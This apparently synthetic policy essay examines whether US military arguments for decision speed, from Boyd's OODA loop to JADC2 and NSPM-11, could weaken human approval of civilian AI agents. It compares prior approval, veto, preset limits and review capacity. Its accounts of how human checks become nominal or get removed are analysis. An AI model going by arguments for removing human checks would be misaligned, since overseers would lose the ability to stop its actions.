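# Military arguments for speed in US AI policy and human approval of civilian AI agents

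## What speed and human authorization mean in this debate

American military writers have long argued that the side that decides and acts faster than its opponent wins, and since 2024 the White House has adopted parts of that argument in national policy on artificial intelligence (AI). Over the same period, companies and public offices outside defense have begun giving tasks to AI agents, software that sends messages, moves money or deletes files on someone's behalf. It is unclear whether the military argument for speed weakens the expectation that a person authorizes these agents' actions, or whether it affects only defense.

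People on all sides of the debate use its main terms loosely, including "speed". Governments broadly agree that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons, but even there, *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) found little clarity about what states mean by a human "in the loop" or "on the loop".

### Three kinds of speed

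Decision speed is how quickly an organization goes from observing something to acting on it. A headquarters increases its decision speed if it orders an interception four minutes after seeing a radar track instead of ten. An insurer does the same if it pays a storm claim in two days instead of three weeks. Neither change requires software to make the decision. The headquarters, for example, may have cut out a briefing.

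Software acts at machine speed when it acts too fast for a person to review each step beforehand. One military example is in the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the Pentagon's main rule on weapons that choose their own targets. It makes special provision for weapons that defend bases and crewed ships against "time-critical or saturation attacks", in which missiles arrive with too little warning, or in too great a number, for an operator to target them one at a time. The operator watches and can stop the weapon, but the weapon selects which incoming missiles to hit. A civilian example is a bank's fraud software, which declines a card payment while the customer is still at the till.

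Adoption speed is how quickly an organization buys a new AI system and puts it into use, not how quickly the system then acts. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave defense and intelligence agencies 120 days to rework their purchasing so that the most advanced models reach their staff quickly. The U.S. federal government's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) also seeks faster adoption in civilian settings. It identifies slow uptake in large organizations as a problem, with healthcare as a leading example, and calls for a "try-first" culture across American industry.

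Someone can call for one of these without calling for the others. A hospital could take the "try-first" advice, buy a note-writing system within a week and still have a doctor sign every note. The Pentagon's rules deliberately slow the introduction of weapons that will act in seconds. Unless a new autonomous weapon falls under an exemption, such as the one for defending bases and ships, three senior officials must approve it before formal development and three must approve it again before it enters service. Faster software can also give people more time. Su and colleagues observe that leaders might have longer to respond to a nuclear attack if AI detects it sooner, but they add that heavier reliance on AI may bring more false alarms.

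The kinds of speed overlap when a person's approval is the slowest step in a process, because anyone who wants faster decisions then has a reason to examine that step closely. The strength of this practical pressure depends on how harmful a delay or a mistake would be.

Military arguments for decision speed usually go back to John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel who presented his ideas in briefings and never published a book. His "OODA loop" links observing, orienting, deciding and acting. In Boyd's diagram of the loop in *A Discourse on Winning and Losing*, observation takes in unfolding circumstances, outside information and feedback from earlier actions. Orientation means making sense of all this, drawing on culture, inheritance, previous experience and fresh analysis. Boyd labelled the decision a "hypothesis" and the action a "test", because the result comes back as something new to observe.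 Suppose a pilot sees an opponent turn, judges from experience that the turn is a feint, holds course and watches what follows. If the pilot completes this sequence before the opponent does, the opponent keeps reacting to a situation that has already changed. Boyd called this operating "inside" the other side's loop. He nearly always used the term "OODA loop" in that phrase, according to Slightly East of New's *Deconstructing The Essence of Winning and Losing* (2025), and defined the loop on paper only in his last briefing, which he finished in January 1996. The archive site *Colonel John Boyd* gives the simpler, popular version, in which the "key insight" is that whoever cycles faster gains an advantage. Military planners later adopted "decision advantage" as a goal, and critics disputed it. The phrase stands for the claim that making better and faster decisions than an opponent brings victory.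 Quality matters as much as speed in that claim, since a pilot who misreads the feint gains nothing by acting on the misreading early.

### Agents, approval prompts and forms of authorization

A civilian AI agent is an AI system used outside defense and intelligence that takes actions, such as sending or deleting something, making a purchase or deciding a claim, rather than only answering questions. Software that reads a customer's complaint, looks up the order and issues a refund is an agent in this sense, while a chatbot that only explains the shop's refund policy is not.

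An approval prompt is a message in which an AI agent pauses before an action and asks a person to allow or refuse it. It might show an $80 refund, the customer's name and two buttons. Some prompts add a third button that allows all later actions of the same kind. A user who presses it gives standing permission and no longer approves those actions one by one.

Human authorization means that a person with authority permits an action. The work this requires of the person varies widely, and it could be substantial at a retailer that receives 600 refund requests a day.

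Under prior approval, which is what people usually mean by "human in the loop", a person must approve each action before the agent takes it. The agent checks the order, drafts the refund and gives its reason, then a clerk reads and approves the draft before the money is sent. At one minute per request, the retailer needs ten hours of clerks' time a day, and a customer who writes at midnight waits until morning.

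Under supervision with veto, or "human on the loop", the agent acts unless a person stops it. The retailer might have the agent list each refund on a clerk's screen and pay it thirty minutes later unless the clerk cancels it. Without the delay, the clerk could stop only later refunds.

With preset limits, a person decides in advance what the agent may do. For example, a manager might let the agent refund up to $100 per order, within 30 days of purchase, once a month per customer and up to $10,000 a day in total. The agent issues refunds within those limits without anyone reviewing each one, because the manager has already authorized refunds of that kind. It sends any other request to a person.

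Reviewing an agent's actions afterward is different from authorizing them. An auditor who samples last week's refunds can recover some of the money, tighten the limits or have the agent switched off, but cannot authorize refunds that have already been paid. Later review may be good enough for an $80 refund, but it helps much less when an agent wrongly cancels a patient's insurance the day before an operation.

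If software acts too fast for anyone to review each step beforehand, prior approval is the only one of these arrangements ruled out. A veto can still work if the system builds in a delay, or if harm accumulates slowly enough for someone to notice and step in. Preset limits work at any speed, provided the person who set them foresaw the cases that matter. An argument that software must act faster than people can follow is therefore an argument against prior approval, but it does not settle which other arrangement should replace it.

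The Pentagon's own categories roughly match these forms. In Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, "in the loop" corresponds to semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected, and "on the loop" to operator-supervised weapons, which choose targets themselves while an operator can step in. Other weapons select and engage targets with no further human input after activation. Even for these, the Department of Defense requires a form of preset limits. The weapon must finish its engagement within a time and an area consistent with the commander's intentions, or else break off or get more input from the operator. The department's general standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", is looser than prior approval. One of the people who updated the directive in 2023 writes in War on the Rocks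 that it is a myth that the directive requires a human in the loop.

The same machine can operate under different forms of human authorization. Anduril, a defense company, has marketed its Altius drone as having an "operator on the loop", and the drone can carry out a whole mission by itself. Yet Just Security cites a 2023 interview in which the company's chief executive said that an operator must make the final call on each target. That is prior approval, and it results from a choice about how to use the drone. A retailer can also choose whether to require prior approval for a refund agent's actions, and can change that choice later by editing a setting.

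The scope of an approval is also harder to determine when it covers a group. An operator of a semi-autonomous weapon may select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks, and let the weapon engage its members. In an example from Just Security, a drone swarm is launched against a formation that aerial reconnaissance detected twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to seek cover. It is unclear whether the original approval still covers a lone tank found nearby. A manager who tells an agent to refund everyone affected by a failed delivery run creates a similar problem on a smaller scale, because the agent must decide who was affected.

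It can therefore help to ask what a person is able to do, rather than rely on the loop terms. Su and colleagues take a list of such abilities from a 2024 United Nations report on autonomous weapons. Operators need enough information about the system and its setting, and they must be able to exercise judgement, to limit the system's tasks, targets, duration, area and scale, to change its mission, and to interrupt it or switch it off. Most of these requirements also apply easily to a refund desk. A clerk who has an "approve" button but can't see the order history can exercise very little judgement, even though each refund formally has prior approval.

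### Duty, default and expectation

An approval prompt may exist because of a legal duty, a product default or a public expectation. Different parties control these, and each can change without the others.

A legal duty to involve a person comes from a statute, regulation or other binding rule. US federal agencies have such duties for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety. According to Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies*, agencies must train staff in oversight, put safeguards in place for human intervention and offer remedies or appeals to people affected by AI-enabled decisions. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* describes the standard as "meaningful opportunities for human intervention". An agency could meet such a standard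 without having a person approve every action in advance, and appeals take place only after a decision.

A product default is the setting a vendor ships its software with. Suppose the refund agent asks for approval before every payment, and then its maker releases an update that makes it ask only for payments above $50. No law has changed, and the retailer's customers may never hear of the update, but far fewer refunds now need a person's approval. Vendors also change defaults to require more approvals, for instance after an embarrassing error.

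A public expectation is what people believe should happen, or assume does happen, when an agent acts on something that concerns them. Customers may still assume that a clerk reviews each refund long after the clerk has moved to other work, or they may stop caring about the review while the law still requires it. Strong survey support for human approval is evidence of what people expect, but not of what the law requires or how the software is set up by default. Nor does a looser default show that the public has come to accept less control.

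Government practice may influence defaults and expectations without binding anyone. The Federation of American Scientists argues that the way federal agencies deploy AI "sets expectations for industry standards, academic research, and public perception". Military habits could plausibly spread in the same way.

### What each kind of policy document can bind

Four kinds of US government document recur in the debate, and their legal force differs widely.

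A presidential national security memorandum is an order from the president to executive branch officials. The Justice Department's *Legal Effectiveness of a Presidential Directive, as Compared to an Executive Order* concludes that such a memorandum has the same legal effect as an executive order and remains in force under later presidents until one of them acts. The 2024 memorandum, the Executive Office of the President's *National Security Memorandum on AI*, outlasted the Biden administration and ended only when President Trump replaced it with NSPM-11 in June 2026. *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021) explains, however, that no statute gives the president a general authority to issue executive orders and that their legal effect varies with the circumstances. NSPM-11 is subject to existing law and available funds, and it creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court.

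NSPM-11 also does not directly regulate how a private company runs a civilian agent. It affects companies as suppliers to national security agencies. The White House told those agencies to end contracts, subject to temporary waivers, with firms that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*, also expects the memorandum to affect what those agencies buy.

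The 2025 AI Action Plan "does not have the force of law", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House AI Action Plan Seeks to Establish Dominance* (2025), which counts more than 90 federal actions in it. Much of the plan reads like a set of orders, with a named office to lead each task, but the tasks appear under the heading "Recommended Policy Actions". Latham & Watkins' *President Trump's AI Action Plan* concludes that the plan therefore doesn't require agencies or private firms to take any specific step. To require one, the administration needs another instrument, such as an executive order, a regulation or a contract term.

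Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 is the best-known American rule on human judgment and autonomous machines. It binds only the department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. It covers only weapon systems and excludes cyberspace capabilities and unarmed platforms. It therefore does not apply to an AI agent that settles travel claims inside the Pentagon, or to a retailer's refund agent, which is also outside the department. The department can rewrite the directive without Congress, and in urgent cases the deputy secretary can waive the senior review of new weapons.

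A memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how agencies spend and manage, binds federal agencies in their own work. The current one on AI use is M-25-21, the Executive Office of the President's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). It sets the duties on high-impact AI and covers systems that contractors run on an agency's behalf. It does not cover AI that forms part of a national security system, meaning a government computer system for military, intelligence or similar purposes, and it does not govern how agencies regulate AI that others use. M-25-21 therefore applies when a federal benefits office has an agent decide claims, but other law governs a private insurer that buys the same agent for its own customers.

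## How military arguments could change civilian oversight, and why they might not

Spillover is a change in civilian rules or practice that military arguments, contracts or systems cause. It can happen without anyone intending it. A regulator might loosen a rule on approvals after a defense official warns about falling behind China, or a software company might ship civilian customers a setting that it first built for an army. The argument that this will weaken human approval of civilian AI agents has four premises:

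1. The side that decides faster wins conflicts.
2. Requiring a person's prior approval for each action costs speed.
3. National AI policy adopts both of these claims.
4. Civilian regulators, buyers or developers take their norms, contracts or products from that policy.

If all four claims are true, people will be asked to approve fewer of the actions that civilian agents take. Critics dispute that speed wins wars, and only the policy documents can show how much of that claim the government has adopted. The delay from approval can partly be calculated, and the idea that civilians borrow from defense can be examined separately.

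### The cost of approving every action

Suppose an agent proposes 1,200 actions an hour and a reviewer needs 30 seconds to check each one. One person can check 120 an hour, or 10% of them. If the agent has to wait for approval, the queue grows by 1,080 proposals an hour. At the end of an eight-hour shift, the reviewer has 72 hours of work waiting.

Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, gives the general condition. An institution can review everything properly only if

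V × L ≤ C

where V is the number of items that arrive for review in a given period, L is the reviewer time each item needs, and C is the reviewer time available. In the example, V × L is 36,000 seconds of work for every hour that passes, while C is 3,600 seconds. The agent's owner can close the gap in four ways:

- Slow the agent to 120 actions an hour. A person still approves everything, but the agent loses nine-tenths of its speed.
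- Employ ten reviewers. This keeps both the speed and the approvals, at ten times the wage bill.
- Review only the riskiest tenth. The other 1,080 actions go ahead each hour within preset limits, if anyone has set them.
- Give each action three seconds. Every action then has a recorded human approval, but the reviewer has little time to notice a mistake.

Evidence from patent examination suggests that cutting review time makes reviews worse. Frakes and Wasserman's *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* followed individual US examiners through promotions that reduced the time they had for each application. After these promotions, examiners scrutinized applications less and granted more of them. Examining a patent takes much longer than checking a refund, so a retailer can't use the result to estimate how many bad refunds a three-second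 check would miss.

Reviewing the riskiest tenth works only as well as the method that ranks the risks. If 12 of the 1,200 actions would do harm and the ranking places nine of them in the top tenth, the reviewer has a chance to stop those nine but never sees the other three. A random ranking would place about one of the 12 in the top tenth.

An organization can combine these measures. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report prepared for Australia's industry department, recommends a maximum workload for each reviewer. When the queue exceeds that limit, the organization slows the system, pauses less important agents or adds reviewers. Automated rules can handle low-risk, reversible actions, while people review those that are irreversible, unfamiliar or likely to have serious effects. The report also advises planting known errors in the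 queue and counting how many the reviewers catch, because tired reviewers may approve by reflex long before anything visibly goes wrong.

High speed therefore forces a choice among the four options but doesn't determine which one to take. A ship's crew under missile attack cannot slow the missiles or bring more operators aboard in time. A retailer can take any of the four, and its decision will depend on wages, how long customers will wait and what a wrong refund costs.

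The retailer may also have to choose again as the work grows. Naito shows that if the review load grows by a fixed percentage each year while capacity grows by a fixed amount, the load must eventually exceed capacity. At 30% annual growth, doubling the number of reviewers postpones that point by about 2.6 years if capacity doesn't otherwise grow, since ln 2 / ln 1.3 ≈ 2.6. Naito has not calibrated this theoretical model against a real institution. The model also describes institutions such as patent offices, courts and academic journals, which don't control how much work arrives because anyone may submit it. A company that runs its own agent can reduce the agent's output.

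The strongest objection to the premise that approval slows agents down is that the delay often doesn't matter, or that selective review can avoid most of it. An agent that drafts refunds overnight can wait for a clerk at eight in the morning if no customer needs the money sooner. An insurer whose agent proposes six policy cancellations an hour can have a reviewer spend ten minutes on each. Supporters of the spillover argument can reply that selective review already weakens human approval, because in the example nobody approves nine-tenths of the actions individually. A competitor that pays refunds at once may also push the retailer to review even fewer. This reply is convincing for large numbers of routine actions, but it gives no reason to drop approval for the rarer actions that could do serious harm, where people have most reason to want it.

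### Why civilians might borrow from defense

Borrowing from defense seems at first to make little sense, because the military case for speed depends on having an opponent. A pilot gains by acting before the other pilot does. Staff at a refund desk deal with occasional fraud, but most customers are not trying to outmaneuver them. Civilian organizations are also subject to different laws from the armed forces. The strongest objection to the fourth premise is that a civilian regulator has no duty to copy the military and often has no good reason to.

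Military arguments for speed could still influence civilian oversight, even though a civilian organization such as a hospital has no enemy. People may borrow from the military for reasons unrelated to whether its arguments fit their own case. A purchasing office may copy a contract clause because it is available, and a developer may maintain one version of a product because two would cost more. Officials also describe a national race with China, which can make a hospital that is slow to use AI look like a weakness in the country's position.

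The second reply depends on confusing the speed of adoption, which is mainly what a national race of this sort is about, with the speed of each decision. Anyone who cites the race to argue for fewer approvals must also show that approvals delay adoption enough to matter. The logic of the military argument therefore doesn't extend to civilian life, but the argument could still affect civilian oversight through the language officials use, the rules they write, the contracts they sign or the products that both the military and civilians buy.

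### Language and securitization theory

Officials can make an ordinary safeguard seem optional by describing AI as a matter of national survival. Securitization theory seeks to explain how such descriptions gain their force. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde gave its fullest statement in *Security* (1998). Wæver had argued earlier in the 1990s, in *Securitization and Desecuritization*, that calling something a security problem is a "speech act", an utterance that performs an action, as a promise does. A state official who uses the word "security" in this way claims "a special right to use whatever means are necessary" against the threat.

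Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) describes how the theory places issues on a scale. A non-political issue attracts little interest from politicians or the public. Governments handle a political issue through their normal rules and procedures. An issue becomes securitized when people accept that it threatens survival and justifies going outside those procedures. *Securitization and the Construction of Security* (McDonald, 2008) explains that in the 1998 book, the speaker's words are only an attempt to securitize an issue, which succeeds only if the relevant audience consents.

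Most people don't consider how long a clerk should look at a refund a political question. Security language could change the answer only if an official first presented slow use of AI as a danger to the country. Legislators, agencies or companies would have to accept that claim, and one of them would then have to remove a check it would otherwise have kept.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) collects examples of American officials and companies using national security or competition with China to argue against AI regulation. Senator Ted Cruz argued that the United States will beat China by innovating faster, not by adopting European-style regulation. OpenAI told the government that state AI laws could undermine national security, and Google asked for federal law to override state laws on the most advanced models, partly for the same reason. It is less certain that lawmakers will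 accept these arguments. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI, whose supporters warned that the country would otherwise lose the race to China, but the measure did not become law. Abiri strongly opposes this reasoning, and his examples concern AI regulation in general. They don't show that security arguments led anyone to remove a human approval step from a civilian AI agent.

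McDonald criticizes securitization theory as too narrow because it concentrates on what powerful people say, on the moment when they say it, and on threats, neglecting other ideas of what security means. The first two criticisms matter most for approvals, since a check can disappear through years of small changes to forms, training and software without anyone giving a speech. Research on military AI supports this point. The peace research institute SIPRI (2025) reports the AutoNorms project's finding that the way armed forces design systems, train staff and use AI can itself reduce the human role. *Governing Acceleration*, a student essay in Oxford Political Review, describes a related change in attitudes, in which commanders surrounded by fast, confident recommendations come to see delay as incompetence. Civilian managers might change in the same way, but the essay is about war.

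The theory also doesn't specify what the exceptional measures will be. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) points out that a government worried about security might make developers limit what their models can do in biology or guard their models more closely against theft, both of which would tighten control. Anyone who expects security language to weaken human approval therefore has to explain why officials would see approval as an obstacle when they could equally see unsupervised agents as a threat.

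### Rules, contracts and shared products

Military rules can influence civilian ones when experts use the same methods in both fields. Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, say that military safety-engineering standards can set precedents for judging civilian systems, and vice versa. They argue that talk of an AI arms race is lowering the safety standards demanded of military AI, and that the effects may reach civilian infrastructure. Rules on human approval could weaken this way if a defense body accepted a weaker form of human review, a standards committee cited it as good practice, and a civilian regulator adopted the committee's text.

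Khlaaf and West's own history shows that an arms race need not lower safety standards. American nuclear researchers developed the first formal methods of risk analysis during the Cold War. Elected representatives, regulators and experts then settled how much risk was acceptable through broad public deliberation, even as the country competed with the Soviet Union. Khlaaf and West object that AI companies now want to make that judgment themselves. If they are right, standards depend heavily on who sets them, and not only on rivalry between states.

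Contract terms can spread from one part of government to another without a change in the law. In March 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for federal agencies, proposed a clause for its AI contracts. The clause would require companies to grant the government an irrevocable license for "any lawful" use of their systems, according to Gibson Dunn's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use-Rights Requirements* (2026). The law firm Baker Botts, in *GSA's New AI Clause*, describes this as turning a demand the Pentagon had made of one vendor into a standard term for all vendors.

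The draft clause limits the vendor's control over how an agency uses its system. This is a separate matter from whether an official approves each action, but the clause could still affect human approval. Suppose a vendor's terms require a person to check benefit claims before its model can reject them. An agency that no longer has to follow those terms could drop the check unless its other legal duties, such as the federal rules for high-impact AI, required it.

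Shared products could bring military settings into civilian use with even less paperwork. A company might build an agent platform for a defense customer that wants few interruptions, then sell it to insurers without changing the settings. Each insurer could turn the approval prompts back on, but only if someone there knew about them and thought it worth the effort. The law may also treat a product differently depending on its original purpose. Tech Policy Press' *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life* reports that a system developed only for military use would not have gone through the European Union's conformity assessment, which covers areas such as risk management and data quality. The article quotes critics who worry about what happens if someone later adapts such a system for civilian use.

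### Containment and common cause

Two other accounts compete with spillover. According to the containment account, separate laws and institutions keep the military argument inside defense, so human approval of civilian AI agents stays largely as it was. According to the common-cause account, human approval does weaken, but for commercial reasons that would exist without the military argument.

Differences in how parts of the US government write about AI offer some support for containment. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells analyzed 25 texts from government, technical organizations and the press, and found that national security and defense bodies tended to write about threats and adversaries, while executive departments more often wrote about risks to manage through regulation. In a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body, 10.67% of the coded passages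 concerned militarization and 3.34% concerned regulation. In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, the figures were 1.60% and 20.32%. The two documents come from different presidencies as well as different institutions, so the contrast can't show that institutions alone keep the two kinds of language apart. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells note that most of the threat-centered texts date from Trump's first term.

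Civilian caution, like legal separation, may keep military arguments from changing civilian oversight. According to Lawfare, legal risk, institutional inertia and economic caution have held back AI in most sectors, while armed forces around the world have moved ahead quickly. A hospital that fears a lawsuit has reason to keep requiring a doctor's signature, whatever the Pentagon does. But this caution may only delay the change until insurers and courts grow used to AI agents.

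The common-cause account holds that military and civilian organizations are changing oversight in similar ways because both have limited capacity for human review and can buy similar software to deal with the problem. Reid and colleagues give several examples of companies that already let agents act within limits. Pactum's agents negotiate with Walmart's suppliers within set parameters, and large retailers run software that changes prices many times a day in response to competitors. Companies have ordinary commercial reasons to do both. The report's advice to reserve human review for riskier actions also rests on reviewers' limited time and attention, not on military advantage.

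### Predictions that could separate the accounts

The three accounts imply different things about when approvals change, what reasons people give, how countries differ and what happens to products unrelated to defense.

| Evidence | Spillover | Containment | Common cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Civilian approvals loosen after a military policy, contract or product changes | Civilian approvals stay much the same after military changes | Approvals loosen as agents become cheaper or more capable, even if military policy stays the same |
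| Stated reasons | Civilian bodies cite national security, competition with China or military practice | Civilian bodies cite their own laws, people's rights and liability | Companies cite cost, delay and overloaded reviewers |
| Differences between countries | Approvals loosen most where military policy stresses speed and civilians share its suppliers | Approvals follow each country's civilian law, whatever its military policy | Approvals loosen wherever companies sell similar agents, including countries with little military AI |
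| Products with no defense link | They keep more approvals than products that armed forces also buy | They keep their approvals unless civilian law or liability changes | They lose approvals about as fast as products that armed forces buy |

A more capable model may reach military and civilian users in the same month. If companies loosen approval requirements soon after a new military policy, the policy may have influenced them, or the new model may have prompted both changes. But if a company stopped requiring approval a year before the policy appeared, the policy can't have been the reason.

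Public explanations are weak evidence of military influence because companies choose them for their audience. The submissions that Abiri quotes show AI firms using national security to argue against rules that would also cost them money. A firm that copied a defense setting might tell customers only that the new version is more convenient. Internal design notes or a regulator's drafting history would be better evidence, especially if they cited a military source that the public version left out.

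Comparisons between countries can test the language route in particular. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026) found that the United States, the European Union and China use similar language about AI safety and risk but have fundamentally different regulatory frameworks. This suggests that similar language alone doesn't produce similar rules. China is a mixed case in Abiri's account. Its leaders also describe AI as a contest between great powers, and in 2023 its regulators dropped a proposed licensing requirement for generative AI, but they kept security assessments and strict controls on content. Even if several countries loosened their rules in similar ways, that would not rule out spillover, because Abiri also describes American pressure on allies to deregulate.

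The clearest test for spillover from military to civilian products is to compare them with products that have no defense link. Suppose a company sells one scheduling agent to both armies and hospitals, and another only to hair salons. If both agents stop asking for approval in the same update, the military connection explains little. If only the shared agent changes, and hospitals hadn't asked for the change, spillover is much more likely. An investigator would still need to check that the shared agent wasn't more reliable than the other, because customers might have given it more freedom anyway.

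## How decision advantage became a military goal

Three official documents published between 2021 and 2023 show how American defense planners made faster decisions a goal for AI, based on the claim that the side that decides faster wins. The documents use similar words for different kinds of speed. All three keep a role for human judgment, but each describes it less precisely than the one before.

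### Three documents and their kinds of speed

Congress set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), chaired by Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. In their March 2021 *Final Report*, the commissioners called it "an invitation to disaster" to defend without AI against adversaries whose AI operates "at machine speeds". They argued that without help from software, people could not keep up with AI-enabled cyberattacks, drone swarms or missiles.

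They also wanted the Pentagon to lay the foundations for widespread use of AI by 2025. That goal concerns how fast the military adopts AI, but their language sometimes blurred this with how fast AI acts. According to CounterPunch, they complained that the government operated "at human speed not machine speed". The complaint stemmed partly from a shortage of digital staff and poor purchasing policies, which the government could correct without letting any software act faster.

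The NSCAI commissioners held that autonomous weapons could comply with the laws of war if their use was "authorized by a human commander or operator". This wording doesn't require a person to approve each shot, since a commander can also authorize a weapon's use by setting limits in advance. The commissioners also held that only people should authorize the use of nuclear weapons. Their chapter *AI and Warfare* describes how information about a target passes from a sensor through a series of people to whatever can shoot at it, and they expected AI to automate some of those steps.

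In one sentence of the executive summary, the commissioners wrote that a machine able to perceive, evaluate and act more quickly and accurately than a person brings a competitive advantage in any field, civilian or military. A civilian manager could quote this to argue for fewer approvals, though the commissioners did not draw that conclusion. They asked for more protection in one civilian setting, so that people affected by the government's use of AI could seek redress and have due process.

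A year later the Department of Defense released its public *Summary of the Joint All-Domain Command & Control (JADC2) Strategy* (2022), which describes a plan to connect the sensors of all the armed services in one network. The summary organizes command around three functions. "Sense" means collecting and sharing data from every domain, from the seabed to space. "Make sense" means analyzing the data and predicting what an adversary will do. "Act" means making a decision and sending it out, so it includes Boyd's separate "decide" step. The purpose is "information and decision advantage", and the planners wanted commanders to "act inside an adversary's decision cycle", which is close to Boyd's own phrase.

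General Mark Milley, then the most senior US military officer, described the aim of Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2) as "dramatically increasing the speed of information sharing and decision making", in C4ISRNET's *Pentagon's JADC2 strategy focuses on approach* (2022). The Pentagon borrowed a comparison from civilian business, likening JADC2 to the ride-hailing company Uber, according to the Congressional Research Service report in USNI News' *Report to Congress on Joint All-Domain Command and Control* (2022).

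The JADC2 planners wrote of combining "the human elements of decision-making" with technology, and expected junior commanders to act on a superior's intent when there was no time to ask. They also expected AI tools to create a need for "predetermined, pre-approved, event-driven, bundled authorities". Under preset limits of this kind, an air-defense officer might receive permission on Monday to shoot down any unidentified drone that crosses a certain line on Tuesday. The planners left open whether software could act on such a permission. In *Pentagon's JADC2 strategy* (2022), Breaking Defense complained more generally that the summary offered little insight into how the military was making the plan work.

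By November 2023 decision advantage had become broader still. The Department of Defense's *Data, Analytics, and Artificial Intelligence Adoption Strategy* (2023), subtitled "Accelerating Decision Advantage", defines the term as "a competitive condition" with five outcomes:

- awareness and understanding of the battlespace
- adaptive planning and use of forces
- "fast, precise, and resilient kill chains", a kill chain being the sequence from finding a target to striking it
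- resilient supply and support
- efficient business operations

In the strategy's list, only the kill chains have to be fast, and the last item covers office work. The timescale the strategy gave, "measured in hours or days, not months or years", was its goal for deploying new software. It was therefore mainly about adoption speed, although the Department of Defense's press release, *DOD Releases AI Adoption Strategy* (2023), promised "decision superiority on the battlefield". The department expected people and machines to work together and referred readers to its existing ethical principles for AI, but the strategy set no rule on when a person must approve what an AI system does.

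### The case for deciding faster

The argument for speed is hardest to dispute when an incoming weapon determines how much time there is to respond. Vehicle defenses such as Trophy destroy incoming rockets within milliseconds, and other systems intercept mortar shells within seconds of detecting them. *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, a 2026 proposal from Americans for Responsible Innovation, would require a minimum delay before most lethal actions but exempts these defenses because they fire at projectiles already in flight.

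Swarms create the same problem through numbers. If sixty drones arrive over two minutes, one operator has two seconds for each. A second operator raises that to four seconds, which is still very little time to tell a hostile drone from a friendly one.

The more ambitious argument, which a 2026 opinion article in The Cipher Brief makes using Boyd's loop, concerns an opponent that removes its own human checks. AI can shorten observing and orienting to almost nothing, but the cycle still runs at a human pace as long as a person makes the decisions. An opponent that also lets software decide could complete its cycle orders of magnitude faster. The article limits this claim to particular decisions in particular environments, and its author still wants people to make most decisions about planning, logistics and personnel.

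Frank Kendall, then secretary of the Air Force, said, "If the human is in the loop, you will lose." He would let people supervise the AI, but thought they would also lose if they tried to intervene. On that view, supervision with a veto would be little more than watching. Hill and Gerras (2024), two professors at the US Army War College, quote him in a three-part series on military AI and explain why Russia and China might remove human checks. Both countries have shrinking working-age populations to recruit from. Their rulers may also trust machines more than soldiers who could turn on them, and they fear that the United States will build such systems first. These motives are plausible, but they don't show that either country has handed lethal decisions to software.

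In *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power*, a National Defense University essay, Annett (2026) looks beyond the speed of individual engagements. She argues that armed forces increasingly compete over "decision-space", the options an opponent still has. A force that acts coherently at computer speed can close off those options before the opponent's leaders have considered them. Annett also sees a drawback in this speed, which leaves political leaders less opportunity to intervene.

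All these arguments depend on a machine's fast decision being about as good as a human's slower one. The Cipher Brief article concedes that the evidence needed to trust machines with such decisions doesn't yet exist for most of the autonomous capabilities that armed forces are fielding or considering. If an opponent removes human checks from an unreliable system, the system may only make mistakes faster.

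### Prediction, judgment and disappointed promises

Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, is mainly concerned with the quality of decisions. He separates prediction, in which a machine analyzes data, from judgment, in which someone decides what to do about the result. Suppose software estimates a 90% chance that an approaching boat is hostile. Whether to sink it also depends on the rules of engagement, what the government wants from the standoff and how the other side would interpret the attack, and a better estimate of the boat's identity would not settle those questions.

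Johnson argues that people who treat Boyd's loop as a race neglect orientation, the step of making sense of what they observe. He argues that automation helps most when the information is good and the judgment fairly predictable. An incoming missile nearly meets both conditions, so his argument is compatible with fast missile defense. But many other military decisions involve poor information and an enemy who reacts.

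He also doubts that armed forces can contain the effects by automating only tactical decisions, because a small clash can have large political consequences. As officers rely more on machine analysis, it also becomes harder to separate their judgment from the machine's prediction. A rule that AI may "only advise" would therefore offer less protection than it appears to.

Johnson's argument is theoretical, and he treats judgment as something machines inherently lack. He wrote in 2022 about the machine learning of the time, so his claims about what machines can't do are less secure now that models have improved. That improvement weakens his point about war much less, because opponents in war hide information and try to mislead.

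Past promises of faster command are another reason for doubt. Reynolds (2022) traces them back decades in *Seeing, Knowing, and Deciding*, a history published by War on the Rocks. In 1970 General William Westmoreland, then the Army's chief of staff, predicted automated battlefields on which commanders would be "continually aware of the entire battlefield panorama". In the 1980s the Pentagon's research agency spent about a billion dollars over a decade on its Strategic Computing Initiative, which was meant to help commanders plan and reason with AI. The initiative fell well short of its aims because of technical obstacles and a lack of money.

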